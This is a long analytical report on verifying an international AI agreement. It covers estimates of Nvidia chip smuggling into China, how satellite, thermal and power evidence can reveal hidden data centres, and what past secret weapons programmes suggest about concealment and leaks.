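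Epoch AI estimates from such reports that 38 to 150 vendors operated in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which multiply to 117,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of the trade. Dividing by 0.82 raises the estimate to 143,000 chips for the year.

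For 2025, the estimated number of vendors has a wider range, 20 to 200, because fewer reports gave a number. Epoch AI also allows for much larger sellers between April and July of that year, when a US ban on the H20 increased demand for smuggled chips. For both years combined, the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving the diversion estimate more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging draws from such distributions pushes the median up towards the mean.

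Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, raising the lower limit to 290,000, higher than in either estimate alone. This would be fully justified only if the errors in the two were independent, but several cases appear on both lists and much of the evidence for each estimate comes from the same newspapers. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, which seems too confident when its own diversion estimate allows for 180,000.

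### Earlier estimates and a forecast from 2023

The table compares three estimates. Epoch AI compiled the figures, except ChinaTalk's 2024 total, which comes from ChinaTalk's article. All numbers are in thousands, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 | H100e, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136 (17–772) | – | 103 (13–599) | – | – |
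| ChinaTalk | – | 216 (123–388) | 140 | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | 169 (66–440) | 280 (110–751) | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The medians are fairly close, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent. ChinaTalk took CNAS's rounded estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, counted each chip as one H100e, and added its own figure for 2025 from a similar simulation. Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's work. Its total is higher because it assumes more chips and faster ones, with B200s and B300s making up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

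CNAS's set of 132 online listings is its only evidence that does not depend on known cases. Where sellers mentioned their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for listings of separate cards. This implies that roughly 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Several sellers may also have advertised the same chips, since 100,000 is more than two-thirds of CNAS's smuggling estimate for the whole year.

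A much lower figure of about 25,000 restricted chips in China, attributed to US officials, also circulated in 2025. It is hard to assess without knowing what the officials counted and up to what date, but it looks too low as a total given the reported cases. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China in about three months of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to around 24,000 chips. If the officials' figure were a total, almost no chips would have entered during the rest of 2024 and 2025.

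Experts had underestimated smuggling before. In October 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *AI chip smuggling into China*, in which Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated that smugglers had moved only hundreds of restricted chips into China that year. For 2025 they forecast 5,500 chips, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000, if China-linked groups attempted large-scale smuggling and governments took no new measures against it. They put the chance of more than 25,000 at about 20%.

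Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is about 50 times Grunewald and Aird's central forecast, and ChinaTalk's is about 40 times. Both medians are above the top of the forecast's interval, although the lower ends of both estimates' intervals fall inside it. Grunewald and Aird predicted the method of smuggling more accurately. They expected the largest volumes to come from real cloud companies that would buy in bulk from Nvidia or server makers and ship many of the chips on to China, which US officials suspect Megaspeed of doing. They also listed Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan among the likely routes.

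Their estimate for the cloud-company route alone was 14,000 chips. They lowered their overall forecast partly because they felt that smuggling large quantities is harder than it looks. This is a reason to be cautious about the similar intuition that nobody could hide a large stock of chips, although moving chips and hiding them are different tasks.

### From a grey market to a secret stock

Even by the high estimates, smugglers needed two years and many buyers to move a few hundred thousand chips, and they sold many of them openly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, sellers advertised whole B200 servers on Chinese social media in 2025, and one company's sales came to almost $400 million. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* notes that purchases by Chinese universities are on the public record.

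Chinese buyers have also been open about their plans to use restricted chips. In July 2025 Bloomberg found project documents for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, that were to use more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. About 70% of the planned capacity was to go into one government-backed complex, according to The Decoder. The documents did not specify how the operators would obtain the chips, and Bloomberg found no direct evidence of centralised purchasing. The plans therefore show demand for more than 115,000 chips but are little evidence of how many arrived.

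More recent evidence comes from loans. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a company in Shanghai had offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The lender's filing included a serial number, which Bloomberg traced to the Taiwanese manufacturer through a public warranty database. A second company had described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed money in 2025 and also disclosed 32 H200 servers there, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

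Local media say the site is designed for up to 800,000 servers, so the disclosed machines are a tiny part of what its operators hope to install. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware there, although the site has ties to Alice Huang. The chips came to light through papers their owners filed in order to borrow, which a state that paid for its own chips would have no reason to file.

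Most discoveries so far have revealed who sold the chips and how they were moved, but much less about where they ended up. The Supermicro charges describe how servers left the legal supply chain. Reports name the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a recipient, but Alibaba denies receiving the servers. If 25% of smuggling is detected, the chance that a rival knows which building holds a particular batch of chips must be lower than 25%. But that rate covers only what has become public, and intelligence services may have found more.

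Open records alone reveal very little of the smuggling. C4ADS used them to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together the shipments were worth about $13.4 million, about half of one percent of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The large cases came to light through audits, inspections, investigations by officials and reporters, and people who talked.

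A state that wanted a single secret stockpile would have some advantages over the smugglers. It could buy chips already in its territory, where US law enforcement has no power, and it would not need to advertise. The price would not stop it either. In 2025 a server with eight B200s sold in China for $420,000 to $490,000, about 50% more than in the United States. At that price, 100,000 H100e would take 5,000 servers and cost $2.1 billion to $2.5 billion, excluding the building, networking and power.

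The supply might have been large enough as well. If Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is right, a state that bought a fifth of everything smuggled that year would have collected about 96,000 H100e. But it would have had to outbid the technology companies that wanted the same chips, and dozens of vendors could have noticed an unusually large buyer. It would then have had to bring the chips together, keep them running and keep everyone involved silent. The smuggling cases include no example of this at such a scale. They also cannot show how likely an attempt is to fail, because a successful one would not be in the records.

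Smuggled chips may also become harder to obtain. In NDTV Profit's *Alice Huang Network's Nvidia Chip Imports May Be Just The Tip*, Jing Yang, The Information's Asia bureau chief, says US and Singaporean investigations have made smuggling considerably more difficult since 2024. US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration. Taiwan charged several people in August 2026 over 74 servers, and Malaysian customs officers seized 30 more at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October.

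Legal sales could reduce demand for smuggled chips, but they had done little to reduce it by late 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the US government allowed their sale in December 2025. Yang says that companies linked to Huang could still supply Blackwell chips after the crackdown.

Under an agreement to limit AI development, inspectors could ask every buyer to show its chips. A cloud company that had bought 136,000 but could show only 86,000 would have to explain the difference at once. If it could not, the inspectors would know that 50,000 chips were somewhere else and would have to search for the buildings that housed them.

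## Satellite images, heat, power use and concealed sites

Searching for undeclared chips means searching for buildings with a lot of power and cooling. The chips are small and look like other computer hardware, but they turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to get rid of. A site with 100,000 H100e is a large industrial plant that satellites can easily photograph, while one with 1,000 can pass for an ordinary commercial building. According to published research, sites start to stand out at roughly 10 megawatts (MW), enough for 5,000 to 10,000 chips of the H100 generation. Nearly all of this evidence comes from sites that nobody tried to hide.

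### What gives a data centre away

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. The cooling equipment is the most informative, because the amount of it indicates how much heat the building produces and therefore how much power it uses. Cooling towers have round fans several feet across and usually stand in rectangular clusters. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with grids of smaller fans. Backup generators look like rows of containers along the main hall, and a substation is typically an open lot with transformers and steel frames.

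These descriptions come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which examines two very large sites in detail. Analysts need a resolution of about 50 centimetres to recognise most features, and better than 30 centimetres for the small chiller fans. The features vary between companies and countries. Operators in hot countries sometimes put substations indoors, water-cooled chillers usually stand inside the building, and some of Amazon's designs may show no clear cooling equipment.

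Epoch AI counts and measures a data center's cooling fans, then uses a model to estimate power from them. The true cooling capacity can be half or twice the model's estimate, depending on fan speed, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the model estimated about 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW.

Construction is easier to see than operation because it changes a large area of land over months or years. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Google site in Nebraska where land clearing began in November 2021, almost two and a half years before the first building started operating. For a later building there, Epoch AI assumes 20 months between foundations and operation.

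The Federation of American Scientists followed similar work at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna is building a 100 MW site. An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows fenced construction yards, but these could have been the start of almost any large building. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Satellite images can therefore show that a company's claims about a known site are wrong. Once the building is finished, much less changes outside, and parked cars may be the only sign of activity.

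A data centre also draws power at a nearly constant rate, whereas most commercial buildings' use varies between day and night. A utility could spot this steady demand in its records. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that crypto mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters and paper mills have similarly flat consumption. An outside inspector would also need the utility to share its records, and a site that generates its own power does not appear in them.

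Finding concealed data centres by their heat is harder than it sounds. Fortune (2026) reports on a study led by the University of Cambridge, not yet peer reviewed, which compared land temperatures around more than 6,000 data centres between 2004 and 2024. The surrounding land warmed by about 2°C on average and by 9°C in some cases, with effects up to 10 kilometres away.

Waste heat alone can hardly explain warming at that distance. A 100 MW site that spread its heat evenly over a 10-kilometre radius would add about 0.3 watts per square metre, while the ground absorbs an average of well over 100 from the sun. Some of the warming probably comes from replacing fields with roofs and roads, which happens around any large development. An average over thousands of known sites also does little to help an inspector identify one unknown site.

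More detailed thermal images may be more useful. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and DataCentreNews UK reports that a planned group of satellites could photograph the same place up to 20 times a day. These figures are SatVu's own claims. SatVu has demonstrated thermal imaging on crypto mines in Texas, where the images indicate whether a known site is running, which is easier than finding an unknown site.

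### How the signs weaken with size

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the detectable signs of sites with between 100 and 10,000 H100e, assuming about one kilowatt per H100e. This is a little low, since Scher and Thiergart estimate about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) include the power for servers and network switches and estimate 150 to 200 MW for 100,000 H100s. The table uses that range for the largest size and Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for the others.

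| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling and buildings | Ordinary sites with similar power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 150–200 MW | Large halls, substations, rows of generators and cooling units | Very large data centres, the biggest crypto mines, heavy industry |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 m² | 335–1,325 data centres worldwide, plus crypto mines, factories and large hospital or university campuses |
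| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 data centres, plus millions of commercial customers |

At a site with 10,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks too large for the building. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building anomalous. But 3% is still 30,000 of every million smaller buildings. Most of these presumably have a modest rooftop unit rather than a tall array on the ground, so an analyst would have to judge the towers' size and layout as well as their presence.

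At 1,000 H100e, even the type of cooling equipment is common. Central chillers serve 19% of US commercial floor space, although only 3% of buildings have them. A site with 100 H100e can use packaged air conditioning, which is found on 43% of commercial buildings. Photographs from a plane or drone can show details centimetres across and the sides of a building, but they cannot identify a site that looks like an ordinary building from the outside. A state can also keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace.

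The data centre counts come from a 2023 survey by Pilz and Heim, which gives a 70% confidence interval of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW and probably misses many private corporate sites and Chinese ones. An inspector who relied on power use alone would also have to examine other large users, such as crypto mines. The US government has identified 137 of these in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Their average capacity is 75 MW, enough for tens of thousands of H100e, and the largest reach 500 MW.

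Other sensors do not reliably detect small sites either. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the site, so monitoring outside connections gives at best a weak signal. Seismic and acoustic instruments can pick up fans and compressors, but only from nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these instruments as a way to confirm a suspicion about a particular place.

### How well searches have worked

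The threshold of 10 MW depends heavily on one experiment. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

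The classifier missed all four test sites below 10 MW, and the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The size at which it starts to fail could be anywhere in that range, or higher if the test included few sites just over 10 MW. Scher and Thiergart's 6 MW cluster of 5,000 chips is in the untested range.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites were above 10 MW, and a perfect score means less if there were few. If there were 20, a classifier that normally misses 14% of them would have about a 5% chance of finding them all. If there were 100, a classifier would need a miss rate of about 3% to have the same chance. They acknowledge that only one analysis supports their threshold, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

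Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* is a much larger survey, covering 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia in August 2026, but it was not designed to measure detection. Epoch AI's researchers usually start with news, rumours, permits or existing databases, then use images to check the location and estimate the capacity. According to 404 Media, they warn that they may never hear of some obscure sites, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Epoch AI has probably not looked for most of the sites missing from the survey, so their absence is weak evidence of how hard they would be to find.

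The Federation of American Scientists is more sceptical about searching with images alone. It focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and says that even these may not be feasible to find without knowing the location, because the buildings can look too generic. It also describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual, which seems to conflict with Clymer's result. Both can be right, because recognising a data centre in a picture of one is much easier than finding it among all the buildings in a country.

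All three pieces of work used sites whose owners made no serious effort to conceal them. Most owners announced their plans, applied for permits or connected to a public grid, and they chose equipment for its cost and performance. A state that wanted to avoid detection would make different choices, and Clymer's test includes no sites built that way. A classifier could therefore find every ordinary large data centre and still miss most concealed ones.

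A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. Suppose there are 100,000 buildings to check, ten of them hidden AI sites, and the classifier finds nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Inspectors would receive a list of about 1,009 buildings, of which fewer than one in 100 were hidden sites. To look for smaller sites, they would have to include smaller buildings. With a million buildings and the same error rates, the list would grow to about 10,000 and still contain only nine hidden sites.

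These numbers are invented, since Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for Clymer's classifier, but the problem arises with any rate above zero when hidden sites are rare. A second source of evidence can shorten the list. If a check of power records confirmed the nine real sites and wrongly flagged only 5% of the 1,000 others, the inspectors could visit the remaining 59 or so buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect visual and power evidence to work well together for this reason. The improvement would be smaller against a state that concealed both the cooling and the power supply, because the second check would tend to miss the same sites as the first.

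Some alarms would come from data centres that aren't used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centre power served purposes other than AI. Some of those sites run classified government networks, and a state might have legitimate reasons to refuse entry to foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), therefore expect satellite and infrared images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They add that suppliers of specialised data centre components could provide leads, because an AI data centre needs much more than chips.

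### Sites that someone tries to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They describe concealment as under-investigated and the range as very uncertain. The range is based more on a lack of evidence that inspectors would find such sites than on evidence that a state could keep them secret.

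Scher and Thiergart are more definite about smaller sites. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. Such a cluster uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to stand out, and they expect a well-resourced state to be able to disguise the cooling. Their judgement is informed but untested. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips, although the state would then have to train across many sites.

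A rival could also hide chips inside a declared data centre, where large cooling equipment would surprise nobody. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checks during construction to ensure that such buildings contain no hidden rooms. Satellite images would be little help. If an analyst can only place a site's capacity between 200 and 500 MW, they could not detect an extra 30 MW, which would power about 25,000 H100e at the Omaha site's current efficiency. Inspectors inside the building would have a much better chance, since they could compare the power supply with the chips they had counted.

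Underwater sites are the only unusual hiding place that researchers have studied in detail. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could run 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They conclude that it is technically feasible but uneconomic, so it would make sense only for an owner who cared more about secrecy than cost and speed. Current technology can easily supply the required 150 to 200 MW by cable, and seawater makes cooling easier than on land. The cluster would consist of roughly 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

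No existing underwater project comes close to 150 MW. Microsoft kept a 240-kilowatt pod with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. An only partly submerged Chinese site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. A 150 MW cluster would need about 65 times as much power.

Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions increased in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many common repairs involve unplugging, cleaning or replacing a network connector by hand, which nobody can do in a sealed pod. Spare chips and duplicate connections could make some repairs unnecessary, but Teague and colleagues expect a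 severe delay even then. They do not estimate the length of the delay or the extra cost.

Such a cluster would also be hard to detect while running. In open coastal water, they calculate that currents would normally dilute the heat until the surface change was smaller than the natural variation of around 0.3 to 0.5°C. In a calm lake or inlet, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a thermal satellite might detect. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the owner's territorial waters. The transformers' hum also resembles the noise of ships, wind farms and pumping stations. Sonar could confirm what was there but would be hard to use secretly.

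The best time to find an undersea data center would be during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables of the size required. The closest existing industry to making large pressure-resistant pods is building full-sized submarines, which some 14 to 17 countries can do. Satellites can watch the shipyards and track the ships, but work that was completed before an agreement began, or that resembled a commercial project, might attract no attention. Repeated maintenance visits would give inspectors another chance to find the site.

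Teague and colleagues think underground sites and ordinary industrial buildings are more likely choices than the seabed. Technicians can reach machines underground much more easily than on the seabed, so a large training run would suffer fewer delays. From above, the excavation may look like mining or civil engineering. The site would still need the same power and have to release the same heat. Seismic instruments can detect underground machinery that cameras cannot see, but inspectors would first need a reason to place them there.

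An existing industrial building would be the cheapest and quickest of the three options because it needs little new construction. Deliveries and staff movements would look normal, and inspectors would not have the long construction period that makes purpose-built sites easy to follow. But once running, such a site may be easier to detect than one underwater. Ten megawatts of cooling could fit in among ordinary factories, whereas 150 MW would be conspicuous anywhere except perhaps beside other heavy industry. Teague and colleagues compare these options only in words, so nobody can yet say how much more likely one is to escape detection than another.

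### Better chips need fewer sites

How easily satellite images and power records reveal a site depends on how much power it uses, while the value of a hidden stock depends on its computing power. As chips become more efficient, a site using the same amount of power can hold more H100e without becoming easier to detect. Epoch AI estimates that Google Omaha has 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of power for computing equipment, or about 840 H100e per MW. It projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per MW. H100e per MW would therefore grow about 1.6-fold a year, the same rate as the general trend in chip performance per watt that Scher and Thiergart cite.

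A site with 10 MW for its chips would therefore hold about 8,400 H100e now and 22,900 in 2028. Hiding one million H100e, Koopmanschap and Barten's rough ceiling, would take about 119 such sites now and 44 in 2028. If each site had the same chance of discovery and the discoveries were independent, the chance that inspectors found none of them would be:

**chance that none is found = (1 − chance of finding one site) ^ number of sites**

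If inspectors have a 2% chance of finding each site over the life of the project, the chance that they find none is about 9% with 119 sites and 41% with 44. By reducing the number of sites needed, better chips would make complete secrecy more than four times as likely, even if inspectors remained just as good at finding each site.

Nobody has measured the 2%, so the table also gives results for 1% and 5%. An additional case uses the Huawei Ascend chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Epoch AI's figures imply about 480 H100e per MW. Another uses only the fifth building planned at Omaha, which Epoch AI expects to add 401,000 H100e with 79 MW of power. The whole Omaha site averages fewer H100e per MW because the older buildings contain older chips.

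| Equipment | H100e at a 10 MW site | Sites for 1 million H100e | None found, 1% per site | None found, 2% per site | None found, 5% per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips, as at Horinger | 4,800 | 210 | 12% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Google Omaha, 2026 average | 8,400 | 119 | 30% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Google Omaha, 2028 average | 22,900 | 44 | 64% | 41% | 10% |
| Google Omaha, fifth building only | 50,800 | 20 | 82% | 67% | 36% |

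The type of chip matters as much as the chance of discovery. A state that had to rely on today's Ascend chips would need more than ten times as many sites as one with the newest chips of 2028. If each site had a 2% chance of being discovered, the state using Ascends would almost certainly lose at least one. Export controls on the best chips therefore make hiding harder as well as slowing visible development. The calculation leaves out power for cooling, so a site that drew 10 MW in total would hold somewhat fewer chips than the table shows.

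More efficient chips also reduce the cost. Epoch AI's estimates for Omaha come to about $38 million per MW in both years, or $380 million for a 10 MW site. At that price, 119 sites would cost about $45 billion and 44 would cost about $17 billion. Small scattered sites would probably cost more per MW than a single large campus, and concealing them would add to the cost.

Inspectors could not detect these sites just by counting data centres, because the world total is too uncertain. Pilz and Heim's range for the number above 10 MW spans almost 1,000 sites, and adding 119 would increase the total by between 9% and 36%, depending on which end of the range is right. A reliable register of ordinary data centres would be much more useful, because inspectors could ask about every building missing from it.

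The assumption of independence is doubtful because the same organisation would probably choose, equip and supply all the sites, so a disguise that worked at one would tend to work at the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the disguise completely defeats the inspectors' methods, and that otherwise they have a 4% chance of finding each site. The average is still 2% per site, but the chance that none is found rises from 9% to about 50% with 119 sites, and from 41% to about 58% with 44. Under this assumption, the number of sites matters much less, and most of the uncertainty is about whether the disguise works.

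Finding one site could also help inspectors find others. They could look for the same equipment, contractors and layout elsewhere, and ask the suppliers where else they had delivered. A single discovery could therefore lose the rival most of its hidden accelerators, although the chance of inspectors finding the first site would be no higher.

The chance of detection per site may not stay at 2% either. Larger sites are easier to see, so a state that concentrated its chips in fewer sites would face a higher risk at each one. If that risk were 21%, ten sites of about 119 MW would have the same 9% chance of all escaping detection as 119 sites of 10 MW at 2% each. But more sites need more builders, drivers, electricians and technicians, any of whom could inform a foreign government even if the building looked ordinary from above.

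## Past secret weapons programmes and human sources

States have hidden weapons programmes that employed far more people than a secret AI project would need. In eight well-known cases, rivals took between a few months and about 16 years to find out. A state that began hiding chips in late 2026 would have to avoid discovery for a little over three years to reach 2030, and four of the eight programmes stayed secret for longer than that.

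### How long past programmes stayed secret

The dates in the table are approximate. Intelligence services often know about a site before anyone mentions it in public, so rivals may have discovered some of these programmes earlier than shown.

| Programme | Work began | Rivals discovered it | Workforce | Main source of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | 1942 | By 1943 | About 125,000 at its peak | Soviet spies |
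| Soviet biological weapons | About 1973 | 1989 | Tens of thousands | A defector |
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | Several thousand | A defector and post-war inspections |
| Iraq, biological weapons | About 1985 | Suspected by 1990, confirmed in 1995 | Probably hundreds | Import records |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | 2002 | No firm figure | Intelligence agencies and a dissident group |
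| Syria, nuclear reactor | About 2001 | 2006–2007 | No firm figure | Satellite images and photographs from inside |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | 2009 | No firm figure | Western intelligence agencies |
| China, missile silo fields | 2020–2021 | 2021 | No firm figure | Commercial satellite images |

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for anyone relying on human sources. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug and vaccine organisation. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. US officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody outside the country could prove otherwise. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik,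 who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

That secret lasted so long despite the large workforce, probably because the laboratories and fermenters looked much like those of a legal drug industry. Iraq's far smaller biological programme had the same advantage. Iraq claimed that its main production plant made animal feed. UN inspectors had been in the country since 1991, but they struggled to disprove this claim until they traced imports of bacterial growth medium far beyond what Iraqi hospitals needed. Nuclear plants have more distinctive equipment, but Iraq still concealed its enrichment work for about nine years. A hidden AI data centre would need as much power as heavy industry, but it would look like thousands of legal data centres.

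Satellite images have often revealed a structure before anyone understood its purpose. US analysts had pictures of the Syrian site before they knew it held a reactor, which the builders had hidden inside an ordinary-looking shell. In 2007, photographs from inside confirmed that it was a reactor. Russia's development of a missile banned by the INF Treaty raised a similar difficulty. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States made its accusation about five years after development began. It may have been impossible to recognise the missile as a violation before the later flight tests.

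The Chinese silos were much easier to recognise. In the summer of 2021, private researchers using commercial images found a field of more than 100 suspected silos, weeks after the discovery of another field. But Good Authority, a website where political scientists analyse current events, points out that the US military had probably known about them for a long time and may have kept quiet to protect its sources. China may also have wanted outsiders to see the silos, so we can learn little from the case about how well it can hide things. The case also suggests that a country could discover a rival's hidden stock of chips without telling anyone.

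### Tips, inspections and programmes nobody found

International inspectors have rarely been the first to find a secret nuclear site. Baker identifies four states in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the IAEA had exceptional powers because the country had just lost a war. Iran declared Fordow to the IAEA, but reportedly only after learning that Western agencies had found it.

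The IAEA's original agreements were designed to check declared sites, so it is not surprising that they failed to reveal secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places at short notice. Baker found almost no case that tests the protocol. No state is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while the protocol applied to it, though inspectors did detect undeclared activities in Iran. Even with these powers, inspectors are slow to rule out hidden sites. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states under the protocol.

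A tip can also take years to confirm. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, but the IAEA did not carry out a special inspection and took several years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Syria said one suspicious purchase was shielding for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents described it as material for filtering acid.

The table omits any programme that nobody has discovered, so it probably makes secrecy look harder than it is. Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear programmes are missing. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which they get only if others know about the weapons. States also sometimes reveal secret programmes when their leaders or incentives change, as happened to some degree in South Africa, Brazil and Libya.

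Both reasons are weaker for AI chips. A state that revealed a covert project would give its rivals reason to demand the chips or abandon the agreement, and it could use a capable model without explaining how the model was trained. A change of leaders or incentives might eventually expose the project, but perhaps not before 2030.

Baker is nonetheless fairly optimistic about tracking chips. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these inspections, which suggests that regular checks deter cheating. For chips, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from a register and ask the operator to show them the matching chips. If many were missing, a small sample would be enough:

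**chance of picking at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing) ^ number checked**

If 5% of registered chips had disappeared, checking 45 would give a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip. The IAEA aims for about this detection rate with the most sensitive nuclear material. Smaller violations require many more checks. In Baker's example of 10,000 illicit chips among 2.5 billion, inspectors would have to check about 580,000.

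Sampling cannot find chips that a state never registered. To find those, inspectors would depend heavily on tips, as they did with the secret nuclear sites. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system whose gaps governments can close quickly if they become more worried. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all developed from weaker ones, but that took decades, and an AI treaty would have only a few years before 2030.

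### How many people would have to keep quiet

A hidden stock of a million H100e would need builders, operators and researchers. The estimates below for builders and operators are based on assumptions, not on staff records from real sites.

At the efficiency of Stargate Abilene, a million H100e would need nearly 1.2 gigawatts of power. If each megawatt of capacity took ten worker-years to build, the total would be about 12,000 worker-years, or 6,000 people working for two years. The workers would not have to know what the buildings were for. A state that moved the chips into existing data centres would need far fewer builders.

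The operators would have to stay for as long as the chips were running. If the state used 119 sites of 10 MW, each with two technicians and a guard on duty at all times, each site would need 15 people, because it takes about five to fill one post around the clock. All the sites together would need about 1,800. With the more efficient chips expected in 2028, 44 sites and about 660 people would be enough.

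Published lists of contributors give a rough guide to the number of researchers involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The number described as core contributors ranges from 85 to 712. The companies define these groups differently and probably leave out many supporting staff.

Operators and researchers together would therefore number roughly 1,000 to 3,000, far fewer than worked on Soviet biological weapons. Many technicians could also believe they were working at an ordinary classified data centre.

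Past leaks can be used to estimate whether such a group could keep a secret, but the estimates vary widely. Suppose 1,000 people knew that the project broke an agreement and had to keep quiet for three years, or 3,000 person-years in total. If the Soviet programme had 30,000 employees, of whom a tenth understood its purpose, it accumulated about 48,000 person-years of secrecy before Pasechnik defected. At that rate, the covert AI project would have about a 6% chance of producing an informant.

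The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the US atomic bomb, had at least three Soviet spies. If its staff worked about 5,000 person-years during the war, the same calculation gives the AI project an 83% chance of a leak. However, several of the Los Alamos spies sympathised with the Soviet Union, while Soviet scientists could rarely travel or speak to foreigners. A closed state that vetted its staff carefully would probably resemble the Soviet case more closely, so a large workforce alone can't be relied on to expose a secret project.

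### Whistleblowers, interviews and watching researchers

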